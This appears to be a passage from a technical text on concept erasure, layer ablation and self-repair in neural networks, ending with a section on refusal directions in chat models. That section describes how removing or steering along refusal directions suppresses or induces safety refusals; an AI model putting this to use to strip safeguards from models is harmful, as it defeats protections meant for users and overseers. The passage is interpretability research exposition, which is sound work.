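An eraser that does more collateral damage can also mislead researchers about which layer matters. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test mentioned earlier, in which LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360, nearly half of the total. They edited one of BERT's layers at a time and let the later layers run as usual.

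Erasing part of speech from BERT with LEACE had only a mild effect on word prediction up to layer 8, and the largest effect came at layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect came at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues conclude that part of speech mainly affects BERT's predictions at layer 11, and that INLP removes too much information for anyone to attribute its effect to the concept.

Their random control deleted only 18 directions, so it doesn't show how much damage deleting 360 would do at layer 6. The original layer-by-layer test by Elazar and colleagues subtracted the effect of deleting an equal number of random directions. After this subtraction, the largest effect for coarse parts of speech was also at layer 11, where INLP reduced performance by 41 points more than the control did. INLP and LEACE thus have their largest effect at the same layer once the comparison accounts for general damage,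 which suggests that this damage caused most of the peak at layer 6.

This agreement holds for words left visible in BERT's input. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12. So BERT may use part of speech at several layers, and which one matters most may depend on the task. A small effect from removing a concept at an early layer doesn't prove that the concept is unused there, because later layers may recover it from the rest of the hidden state.

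### The most readable layer and the layer that matters

The layer where a probe works best is not always the best place to intervene. For part of speech in BERT, the best place to intervene is layer 11, but probes do best at earlier layers. Jiang found the opposite mismatch in models fine-tuned on brackets, where probes worked best near the end of the model but deleting their direction did the most damage several layers earlier.

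| | Best layer for the probe | Relative drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Relative drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (layers 0–11) | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M (layers 0–23) | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M (layers 0–23) | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

Probes in Pythia-160M are close to perfect from layer 6 onwards, so the position of their peak means little. The damage also varied greatly between runs: the 21.2% damage in Pythia-410M had a standard deviation of 23 points.

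These drops also don't show where the models use nesting depth. At Mamba's last layer, the output step has to get the answer from the hidden state, yet deleting the probe's direction reduces accuracy by less than 1%, so the output step must be using depth information from other directions. Ablating a single direction at each layer therefore measures how sensitive each layer is to losing that direction. The model may still rely heavily on the concept at a layer where the drop is tiny.

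Researchers had met a similar problem when editing facts in language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. Researchers then copy hidden states from the run without noise into the noisy run, one group of layers at a time, to see which groups restore the answer.

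Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works better at the layer where tracing suggests it is stored. They used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP to make the model give a new, false answer. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

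The 94.7% is less informative than it sounds, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and all the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the high success rates show that an edit can work at a layer far from where tracing locates the fact. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship between tracing results and editing success when they used other editing methods, models and measures of success. They did find one when they changed the editing task to resemble tracing, but even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

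Causal tracing tests whether restoring a hidden state is sufficient to bring back an answer, and ROME tests whether changing a layer's weights is sufficient to produce a different one. Neither test shows that a layer is necessary. The two tests can succeed at different layers, because later layers can override what earlier ones wrote.

A small exploratory experiment from 2026 found a gap of about six layers for personality traits in a 28-layer chat model. It used pairs of system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, to switch sycophancy, agreeableness and risk-seeking on and off. Probes separated the two conditions best at layer 21 for sycophancy and at layer 20 for the other two traits. The experiment then reduced the weights of one layer at a time to 2 bits each, which damages everything the layer does, and compared the loss of the trait with the loss of accuracy on science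 questions.

Damaging a layer never affected agreeableness or risk-seeking more than it affected accuracy on science questions. For sycophancy, damaging layer 19 reduced the rate from 97% to 55%, while science accuracy fell by 17 points. When attention and MLPs were damaged separately, a large effect appeared in an earlier layer. Damage to the attention heads in layer 14 reduced sycophancy by 25 points more than it reduced science accuracy, and the effects at layers 12, 13 and 16 were smaller.

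The six-layer gap refers to these attention heads, but the largest effect, 28 points, came from the MLP at layer 18, only three layers below the probe's peak. The experiment used one model, one run and about 150 questions per trait, so the exact distance is uncertain. Storing a layer coarsely damages it in every direction at once, so the result shows that layers 14 and 18 contribute to sycophantic answers, but not that they do so through the direction the probe found.

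## How later layers rebuild an erased concept

Editing hidden states at one layer doesn't change the input text or the weights of later layers. If the model computed the erased concept from other information in the residual stream, that information is usually still there, and a later layer can compute the concept again. A probe for the concept then fails right after the edit but succeeds a layer or two later. This may be one reason erasing part of speech from BERT's earlier layers had so little effect on its predictions.

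### Erasing a result but not its ingredients

Suppose a hidden state with three entries describes a very short film review. The first entry is −1 if the review contains "not" and 1 if it doesn't. The second is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". The third is the review's sentiment, which is the product of the first two.

| Review | Original state | After LEACE | After the next MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
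| bad | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
| not good | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| not bad | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) |

If all four reviews are equally common, "not" appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, and so does "good". The first two entries therefore have no linear relation to sentiment. LEACE leaves them alone and sets the third entry to zero, after which no linear probe can recover the sentiment. But the next MLP may compute

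|h₁ + h₂| − 1

and add the result to the third entry. This is 1 when the first two entries agree and −1 when they don't, which is exactly the sentiment.

Attention can also rebuild an erased concept by bringing in information from other tokens. To erase part of speech, LEACE uses each word's hidden state and that word's own label, so the state of one word can still predict the label of the next. In "the run", the state of "the" may still indicate that a noun is coming, and an attention head can add this information to the state of "run".

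Rebuilding is even easier after direction ablation. If a second copy of the concept survives along another direction, a later layer can rebuild the concept by amplifying that copy, which takes only a linear step.

After the edit, the later layers apply the same weights as before, so they rebuild the concept only if those weights happen to compute it, or something close to it, from what remains. To test this, researchers fit one new probe immediately after the edit and others at later layers. If the first probe does no better than chance and a later one succeeds, the later layers have rebuilt the concept. If the first probe still beats chance, the later layers may only have passed on what the edit left behind.

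### Self-repair and spare copies

McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, had already disabled individual components of language models, such as attention heads, and measured the effect on the output. Zhu (2026) recounts in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* that later components made up for part of the loss, and that this compensation varied between prompts.

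Some of this self-repair comes from the rescaling in the final normalisation. Suppose the final state is (4, 3), where the first entry is the evidence for the correct answer and one head contributed 2 of the 4. Dividing by the state's length, 5, gives the answer a score of 0.8. Without the head, the state is (2, 3) and its length is 3.61, so the score is 0.55. If the model had still divided by 5, the score would have been 0.4. According to Zhu, this rescaling explains at most 30% of self-repair.

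Self-repair and rebuilding are easy to confuse because both make an edit look ineffective. In self-repair, the model's output recovers after someone disables a component, but the information that component handled may never have left the residual stream. In rebuilding, later layers recompute information that an edit removed from one layer. Rebuilding a concept can contribute to self-repair, but rescaling can also raise an answer's score without any layer recomputing a concept.

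A component may also be dispensable because others already do the same work. Heads in one layer run in parallel, so none of them can change its output when another is removed. If a probe can read the same information from that layer after one head is removed, the other heads must already have been supplying it.

### A galaxy's size in an astronomy model

The clearest test of rebuilding comes from *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a version of AION-1, a transformer trained on astronomical observations, that has twelve layers and about 300 million parameters. It uses the model to predict a galaxy's redshift, the shift of its light towards longer wavelengths, which indicates how far away the galaxy is.

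The model receives nine numbers, mostly measurements of the galaxy's brightness, and an image split into 576 tokens. When the model is given only the numbers, a small network trained on its final hidden states predicts redshift with an R² of 0.869. Adding the image raises this to 0.931. R² is the share of the variation in redshift that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

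The erased concept is spatial extent, or how spread out the galaxy looks, measured by how much of its light falls outside a small circle. The model clearly uses it. Replacing every image with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered the R² for redshift to 0.556. R² fell furthest for the most spread-out galaxies, to 0.309.

One attention head in the first layer seemed to be responsible. A probe on its output alone predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.767, higher than for any of the other eleven heads. But disabling it changed the R² for redshift by less than 0.002, even within groups of galaxies of similar extent. The head was redundant, since a probe on the other eleven together still predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.771.

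They then used LEACE to erase spatial extent from the output of the first layer and let the remaining eleven layers run as usual. The table shows the R² of newly fitted linear probes on held-out galaxies. For the control, they fitted the eraser after shuffling the values of spatial extent among the galaxies.

| | Extent, unedited | Extent, erased | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
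|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 output (edited) | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After layer 2 attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Layer 2 output | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| Layer 6 output | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| Final hidden states | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A single attention step restored almost all the linear information about spatial extent. The model's first attention step had done something similar, raising the R² for spatial extent from 0.577 in the original tokens to 0.892. The eraser removed only one direction out of 768, so most of the information the first layer had used was still available to the second.

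The zero in the table applies only to the average over a galaxy's tokens, because Zhang and colleagues fitted both the eraser and the probes on these averages. Individual tokens could still carry the concept. Suppose an image has two tokens, one for the centre and one for the edge, and the galaxy's extent is y. Let the hidden states be (y, y) for the centre and (y, −y) for the edge, so that their average is (y, 0). Setting the first entry to zero leaves (0, y) and (0, −y). These average to (0, 0), so a probe on the average cannot recover y, even though each token's second entry still contains it, up to sign.

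Now suppose an attention head gives the centre a weight of 75% and the edge 25%, and adds the weighted average, (0, 0.5y), to both tokens. The new average of the two tokens is then (0, 0.5y), so the probe can read the extent again. Something like this may have happened in AION-1. The experiment can't distinguish it from a fresh computation of spatial extent, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know whether the model recomputed the old representation or formed a different one. In either case, the edit would fail to stop the model from using the concept.

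The results for redshift are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues describe a partial recovery, since erasure lowered the R² by 0.105 at the first layer and by 0.054 at the end. But the recovery was almost complete after the second layer's attention, where the R² was only 0.006 lower than without erasure. The gap then widened again because the R² improved less over the later layers than it did in the unedited model. The rebuilt version of spatial extent may have been less useful to these layers, whose weights were trained on the original version. The eraser may also have removed other information that correlates with extent.

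General damage explains only a small part of the final loss, as the control eraser caused a loss of 0.011. That control is stricter than deleting a random direction, because chance correlations tend to be largest along directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, and an eraser fitted to shuffled values usually removes one of those. However, the new probes at the end could adapt to the edited states. The small network that predicts redshift could not, so its predictions may have worsened more.

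Later layers don't always recover from an edit. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced everything the first layer had added to the residual stream with what it would have added for a different galaxy's image. The R² for redshift fell to −0.11, which is worse than a constant guess, even though the tokens of the correct image were still in the stream. This edit was much larger than the erasure, so the two are not directly comparable. It also supplied false information instead of only removing some, which probably matters too.

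### A trace of memorised text

The evidence for rebuilding is weaker in Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model that can recite standard texts such as the MIT software licence almost word for word. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish seven memorised texts from paraphrases. They tested each probe on a text left out of its training, so it could succeed only if memorised texts had something in common.

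This procedure may distinguish even two sets of paraphrases that the model has not memorised. Rupa and Andy therefore repeated it with two such sets and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the original accuracy. They call the difference the gap, which was largest at the fourth layer (0.643).

Deleting the probe's direction at the fourth layer reduced the gap there to 0.161, and the gap partly recovered by the sixth layer. Its average over all six layers fell from 0.323 to 0.193. An edit at the fourth layer can't affect the first three, so these averages imply that the gap was still about 0.15 lower than normal at the fifth and sixth layers. The trace recovered less fully than spatial extent in AION-1, which returned nearly in full.

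The trace also never disappeared completely, so the later layers may have amplified what remained at the fourth layer instead of recomputing it. Not all of the gap is due to memorisation, because a version of the model with random weights had an average gap of 0.188. In that version, however, the gap was largest at the first layer and had vanished by the last, so training must be responsible for most of the trace in the deeper layers.

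The model kept reciting the texts. The average log-probability of the memorised tokens fell by at most 0.116 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so tokens became at most about 11% less likely on average. Rupa and Andy conclude that the directions a probe uses are separate from those the model uses for recitation. That is plausible, but the model could also have used the trace that later layers restored.

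### Early and late edits in merged models

If later layers rebuild what an edit removes, the edit should have more effect near the end of the network, where few layers remain. Zhu tested this in models that combine two skills, made by fine-tuning two copies of a base model separately, for example on code and on safety, and adding both sets of weight changes to the original weights. Zhu used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers.

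The edit removed the part of the hidden state that exists only because the two changes interact. Write h₀ for the hidden state of the base model, h_A and h_B for the two fine-tuned models, and h_AB for the merged one. The interaction is

I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h₀

If one entry is 1 in the base model, 3 in the first fine-tuned model and 2 in the second, the changes are +2 and +1, so adding both to the base value would give 4. If the merged model has 4.5, the interaction is 0.5.

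Zhu subtracted the interaction, I, from the merged model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt and let the later layers run. The table shows how much of the interaction, measured by its length, had returned by the end of the network. For the model that combined code and safety, it also shows how much the edit reduced the interaction in the next-word predictions. This second measure compares the model's predictions with those the two separate changes would give if their effects were added together.

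| Edited at layer | Interaction rebuilt by the end | Reduction in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | about 0 |
| 8 | 99% | about 0 |
| 20 | 84% | 0.026 to 0.041 |
| 25 | – | 0.037 to 0.058 |

The recovery exceeded Zhu's prediction that between 30% and 95% of the interaction would return after an edit at layer 8. The interaction returned in almost the same direction as before. The merged model still had both sets of weight changes, and its hidden states still contained their separate effects. Each later layer could therefore produce the interaction again, just as the MLP in the film-review example could recompute the sentiment.

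Differences in the size of the edits can't explain the result. The early edits were somewhat smaller, because the interaction makes up less of the hidden state at early layers. But between layers 3 and 25 the relative size of the edit grew only three- to fourfold, while its effect on the predictions grew about a hundredfold. The amount that later layers rebuilt doesn't fully explain the result either. After an edit at layer 14, 94% of the interaction returned, but Zhu still reports a reduction of 0.028 in the predictions.

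An edit at a late layer can change a model's predictions without changing the behaviour people care about. When Zhu merged six skills at one and a half times the normal strength, the model's code-writing scores in three runs fell to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67, compared with about 0.9 for a model with one skill. Removing the interaction at layer 25 left all three scores unchanged.

The edit may have failed because it affected only the last token of the prompt, and the interaction then returned with every new word. Zhu therefore also removed the interaction at every token and at up to three late layers at once, but the model still couldn't write code properly. The separate changes were evidently enough to cause the problem, so removing their interaction could not have solved it, whether or not later layers rebuilt that interaction.

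### Models that run the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Such a model is especially likely to rebuild an erased concept, because the layers that computed it in one pass run again in the next. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. They found directions for individual words by measuring how small changes in a hidden state affect a later one and averaging over many prompts.

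One prompt required the model to name the currency of the country shaped like a boot. After the first pass, the hidden states mostly corresponded to words such as "footwear". In the second pass they corresponded to "Italy", which doesn't appear in the prompt, and they still did in the third and fourth passes.

Wang and Reid tested whether the model needs such concepts to answer by deleting the direction for the concept each prompt was about. When they deleted it in several passes, 71% of previously correct answers stayed correct. When they deleted it in the second pass alone, all 42 did, so the later passes could evidently make up for the loss.

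Later layers usually could not make up for the removal of more directions. At each layer and token, Wang and Reid removed the ten word directions that together best reconstruct the hidden state. When they did this only in the second pass, 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct. Removing the directions of ten random words left 87% to 97% of answers correct in the models they tested.

This result shows that an edit can fail because it is too narrow, even at a layer that matters a great deal. It doesn't show that the model stores each concept along ten directions, because the ten directions capture whatever is most prominent in the hidden state, which may include much of the question as well as the concept. They probably also account for far more of the hidden state's variation than ten random words do, so the control doesn't rule out general damage.

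Inserting a concept shows more clearly how the later passes undo an edit. Wang and Reid replaced one concept's direction with another's, such as that of a different country, and counted how often the answer changed to match the new concept.

| Passes with replacement | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Second only | 21% |
| Third only | 29% |
| Fourth only | 25% |
| Second, third and fourth | 38% |

Replacements in the second pass that failed had often worked at first. At the end of that pass, the new answer typically ranked seventh among all possible next tokens, but two passes later it had dropped to 44th and the original answer was back in first place. Replacements in the fourth pass failed for a different reason, since no later pass could undo them. The original answer was already firmly established by then, and the new one typically ranked no higher than eleventh. Editing later is therefore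 not always better, even when later layers rebuild what an earlier edit removes.

Wang and Reid also traced the rebuilt information in another looped model, Huginn, to an encoding of the prompt. Huginn can run the same four layers 16 or more times, and it adds this encoding back in before each pass. Wang and Reid removed the encoding from the ninth pass onwards. Before that, the answer typically ranked around eleventh in the hidden states. It fell to rank 2,749 in the first pass without the encoding and soon afterwards to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

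Removing the prompt could have damaged the model in other ways, so the researchers also replaced the prompt's encoding with that of a prompt that differed in one word. In all 30 tests the model switched to the answer for the new prompt, even when only four or five passes remained. Huginn keeps working out its answer from the prompt instead of carrying it from pass to pass in the hidden state, so deleting the answer from an early pass would leave the prompt it comes from intact.

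### Erasing a concept at every layer

If later layers can rebuild a concept, the obvious response is to erase it at every layer. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. They fit the erasers in order:

1. Run labelled text through the model up to the first layer to be edited.
2. Fit LEACE to the hidden states and their labels.
3. Replace the hidden states with their edited versions.
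4. Run the next layer on the edited states.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the last layer.

The stored edits can then be applied, in the same order, to any new text.

An eraser fitted to hidden states from the unedited model may not work once the earlier edits are in place, although it would be simpler to save the states from all layers in one run and fit every eraser independently. Suppose that in the unedited model, the means of two classes at layer 2 differ by (2, 1). The 2 is left over from layer 1, and layer 2 has computed the 1 from a nonlinear trace. For simplicity, suppose also that the hidden states vary equally in all directions, so that LEACE just subtracts the component along (2, 1).

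With an eraser at layer 1, the part left over from that layer disappears, and the means at layer 2 differ only by (0, 1). The component of this difference along (2, 1) is (0.4, 0.2), so the independently fitted eraser turns it into

(0, 1) − (0.4, 0.2) = (−0.4, 0.8)

The class means still differ, and the eraser has put the concept back, with the opposite sign, into the first entry, from which the earlier edit had removed it. Fitting the erasers in order avoids this, because the second eraser is then fitted to the actual difference, (0, 1), and removes all of it.

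Belrose and colleagues used concept scrubbing to test how much language models rely on part of speech. They measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The table shows the results for LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Edit at every layer | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
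| Random directions | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| SAL | 3.24 |

A score of 0.69 means the model gives the correct next byte a geometric mean probability of about 62%. With LEACE at every layer this falls to about 30%, and with SAL to about 11%. Erasing random directions had no measurable effect, so the drop depends on which directions the edit removes.

Still, not all of the loss with LEACE comes from missing information about part of speech. Given the same hidden states, SAL would remove the same directions as LEACE and differ only in where it puts the edited states. Yet SAL raises the score by another 1.51 bits per byte, more than the 1.04 that LEACE adds to the unedited score. Moving hidden states to unfamiliar places can therefore do more harm than all the loss one might attribute to missing part-of-speech information, and LEACE moves them too. LEACE makes the smallest average change at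 each layer, but this doesn't guarantee the smallest effect on the final predictions after dozens of edits.

The evidence of damage is even stronger for Pythia 12B, whose loss is 3.20 bits per byte after scrubbing with LEACE. A unigram baseline, which predicts each token only from how common it is, has a loss of 2.66. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information could still do at least as well as this baseline, because token frequencies don't depend on the hidden state. The scrubbed model does worse, so at least 0.54 bits per byte of its loss must come from how the later layers respond to the edited states rather than from the absence of the concept.

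The random control doesn't detect this kind of damage well, because hidden states hardly vary along most random directions. A better control would fit the erasers to shuffled labels at every layer, as Zhang and colleagues did at one layer of AION-1.

Scrubbing may still let the model use the concept between erasures. In AION-1, spatial extent was readable again after the second layer's attention, before that layer's MLP had run, so an eraser placed only between whole layers would not keep the concept from that MLP. LEACE also removes only linear information, so an MLP may compute the concept from the nonlinear information that remains and use it within the same step, before the next eraser removes it.

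### Several layers and a narrower concept

Part of speech is an unusually broad concept, because it helps to predict almost every word. A narrower concept should be easier to remove without harming the model's general performance. Rupa and Andy tried this with the trace of memorised text. They removed up to four probe directions at the fourth, fifth and sixth layers of Pythia-70M, fitting a new probe after each removal. Probe accuracy fell to 0.48, about chance. Scores on five standard tests changed by no more than 2.9 percentage points and rose by 0.19 points on average.

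These scores suggest that the edit does far less damage than concept scrubbing, but the model was barely better than guessing before the edit, so its scores had little room to fall. It had scored 26.6% on a test with four options per question and 51.6% on one with yes-or-no questions.

Rupa and Andy also trained the model to reduce the trace at all six layers. Their method penalises differences between a memorised text and its paraphrase along the probe's direction, and regularly updates that direction as the model changes. This training lowered the log-probability of the memorised texts by 3.25 nats per token, making each token about 26 times less likely. Deleting the direction at one layer had lowered it by at most 0.116 nats. Ordinary text became only slightly harder to predict, by 0.055 or 0.121 nats per token, depending on the test set.

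Yet the trace was still readable at the last layer, where a new probe misclassified every text it had not seen before, so reversing its answers would have classified them all correctly. The training had suppressed recitation without making the memorised texts linearly indistinguishable from the paraphrases. It also changed the model's weights, including those that later layers would use to rebuild the trace, so the much larger effect can't be attributed only to editing more layers.

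## One direction or several: refusal in chat models

Chat models refuse some requests because they are dangerous, and others because the model lacks the information to answer. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction mediates refusal in the chat models they tested. Later studies found many more directions that control refusal, so refusal is a good test case for studying how many directions control a behaviour. But a model with many such directions can still have only one mechanism for refusing.

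### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. Each direction has to meet two conditions. Adding more of it must make refusal more likely, and removing it must stop refusals without changing the answers to harmless requests. A concept cone is a region in which every direction meets both. Its edges are N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N, and it contains every combination

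r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. In two dimensions, the cone with edges (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the top right quarter of the plane.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions worked poorly, but this happened more slowly in the larger Qwen models, perhaps because their hidden states have more room for separate directions (5,120 entries in the largest model and 1,536 in the smallest).

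However, a single mechanism can produce a cone. Suppose two entries of the hidden state are (1, 1) for requests that the model refuses and (0, 0) for all others, and later layers cause a refusal whenever the sum of the two entries exceeds 1.5. Removing a unit vector r = (r₁, r₂) from (1, 1) changes the sum to

2 − (r₁ + r₂)²

If neither r₁ nor r₂ is negative, (r₁ + r₂)² is at least 1, so the sum falls to 1 or less and the refusal stops. Adding any of these vectors raises the sum. Every direction in the top right quarter therefore meets both conditions, although the model compares only one sum with one threshold.

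### Perpendicular directions are not always independent

If two unit vectors u and v are perpendicular, removing v from a hidden state leaves its component along u unchanged:

u·(h − (h·v)v) = u·h

Removing one of two perpendicular directions, u and v, leaves the component along the other unchanged only at the edited layer. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the whole hidden state, so the component they add along u can depend on the component along v. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference-of-means direction. Removing either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

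They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Write h_l for the hidden state at layer l in a normal run and h_l(−v) for the hidden state in a run that removes v. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(h_l, u) = cos(h_l(−v), u)

cos(h_l, v) = cos(h_l(−u), v)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

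Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this condition. Removing several together affected refusal more than removing one, and the researchers concluded that refusal has several independent mechanisms.

The condition does not support a conclusion that strong. If we add a third entry of 10 to the earlier example, to represent everything else in the hidden state, we get h = (1, 1, 10). Removing the second entry changes its cosine with (1, 0, 0) only from 0.0990 to 0.0995. If later layers don't change these entries, the two directions are almost exactly representationally independent, even though they still contribute to the same sum. Removing both lowers the sum more than removing one, so a cumulative effect is also compatible with one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all their directions for the same target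 responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Directions that look very different can even have exactly the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the effect of a small push v as

change in output ≈ a·Jv

where a is the strength and the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the hidden state. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then v and v + n have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first entry, (1, 0) and (1, 5) work equally well, although they are 79° apart.

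The experiments covered five traits, including formality and politeness, but not refusal. They compared steering vectors from two methods, whose cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and found only small differences in the resulting text. This evidence is less convincing than the algebra, because two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 point in partly opposite directions, and their similar results could also mean that neither had much effect.

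### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover incomplete questions, tasks the model can't do, and "humanizing" questions that treat the model as a person. Another consists of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

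Each category's direction was the difference between the average hidden state for prompts that call for refusal and the average for harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but the full range was much wider.

| Categories | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 | 24° |
| Unanswerable questions and unsupported tasks | 0.80 | 37° |
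| Professional advice and humanizing questions | 0.47 | 62° |
| General safety and incomplete questions | 0.13 | 83° |
| Incomplete questions and mistaken refusals | −0.06 | 94° |

Sampling error explains little of this variation, because new samples from the same category gave directions with an average cosine of at least 0.95. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

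A cosine of 0.5 doesn't show that two kinds of refusal have anything in common. Joad and colleagues used the same harmless prompts as the baseline for ten of the 11 categories, which makes the directions more alike. Suppose the average hidden states are (1, 0, 0) for one kind of refused request, (0, 1, 0) for another and (0, 0, 1) for harmless prompts. Subtracting the harmless average gives refusal directions of (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their cosine is 0.5, although the two kinds of request share only their difference from the harmless prompts.

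Although the directions point at different angles, steering along them had similar effects. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, and Gemma without steering refused half of those it should refuse and half of the harmless ones. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of each. This alone is weak evidence that the directions work the same way, because any direction that causes refusal will look the same once the model refuses almost everything.

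The results at moderate strength are more informative. At one such strength, steering along the safety-related directions made Gemma refuse 56% to 82% of harmless prompts, compared with 38% to 40% for the four directions in the other cluster. But the difference mostly disappears when the directions are compared at strengths that produce the same rate of mistaken refusals. The direction for humanizing questions needed twice the strength of the one for crimes to make Gemma refuse 66% of harmless prompts. At those strengths, Gemma refused 100% of the prompts it should refuse with the humanizing direction and 98% with the crimes direction. One would expect this if both directions raise the same score but one raises it less per unit of strength.

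Ablation revealed differences that steering had not. Removing a safety direction suppressed most safety refusals, but the models still refused many requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Those refusals must depend partly on other components of the hidden state.

The choice of direction also affected the reasons given for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for humanizing questions, all 25 of its refusals of harmful requests cited its own limitations. With the direction for crimes, 88% of refusals cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where safety was still the most common reason with the humanizing direction.

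The categories also differ in subject matter, so Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep their topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the resulting directions raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting safety prompts as unclear requests had no such effect. The directions therefore seem to reflect the reason for refusing as well as the topic, at least for some categories.

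### Shared and specific parts in a sparse autoencoder

To explain how different directions could have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder computes

z = σ(Wh + b)

where σ sets every value below a threshold to zero. The entries of z are called latents, and most are zero for any given hidden state. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by giving each latent its own direction d:

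h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_k d_k + c

Training adjusts both parts so that the reconstruction is accurate but uses few latents at once. For Gemma 2 9B, the autoencoder has 16,384 latents for a hidden state with 3,584 entries. Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

Two refusal directions can differ a lot even if they combine the same latents. For example, if two latents have perpendicular unit vectors d₁ and d₂, the cosine between 3d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + 3d₂ is only 0.6.

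Joad and colleagues ranked Gemma's latents for each of 11 categories of refused prompts, by how much more often they were active for those prompts than for answered ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 latents appeared in all 11 lists. They describe these as a shared core, with a smaller number of latents specific to certain categories, such as harassment or requests to transcribe audio.

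The size of this core is uncertain. Only about 91 latents are active at once in an autoencoder of this size for Gemma, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many whose activity hardly differs between refused and answered prompts. If the ranking put tied latents in the same order every time, the lists would look more alike than they should. The steering results are better evidence of shared features, because steering used only ten latents per category. Steering with these latents reproduced much the same trade-off, while random latents had much weaker effects.

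*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe's refusal direction and the direction of one latent were nearly perpendicular (81° apart), but steering along either changed the model's behaviour in the same way. Steering along the probe's direction also activated the latent, so both directions affected behaviour through that latent.

### One shared control or several mechanisms

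These results allow two explanations. A model may have one refusal mechanism that different kinds of request can trigger, or several separate ones.

Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 for dangerous requests and another is 1 for unanswerable ones. A model with one shared control refuses if the sum of the entries exceeds 0.5, while a model with two mechanisms refuses if either entry does. In both models, a strong push along either entry causes refusal, and removing the first entry leaves refusals of unanswerable requests intact. The steering and ablation results therefore fit both explanations. Adding 0.3 to both entries of a harmless request would be a better test, because only the model with the shared control would refuse.

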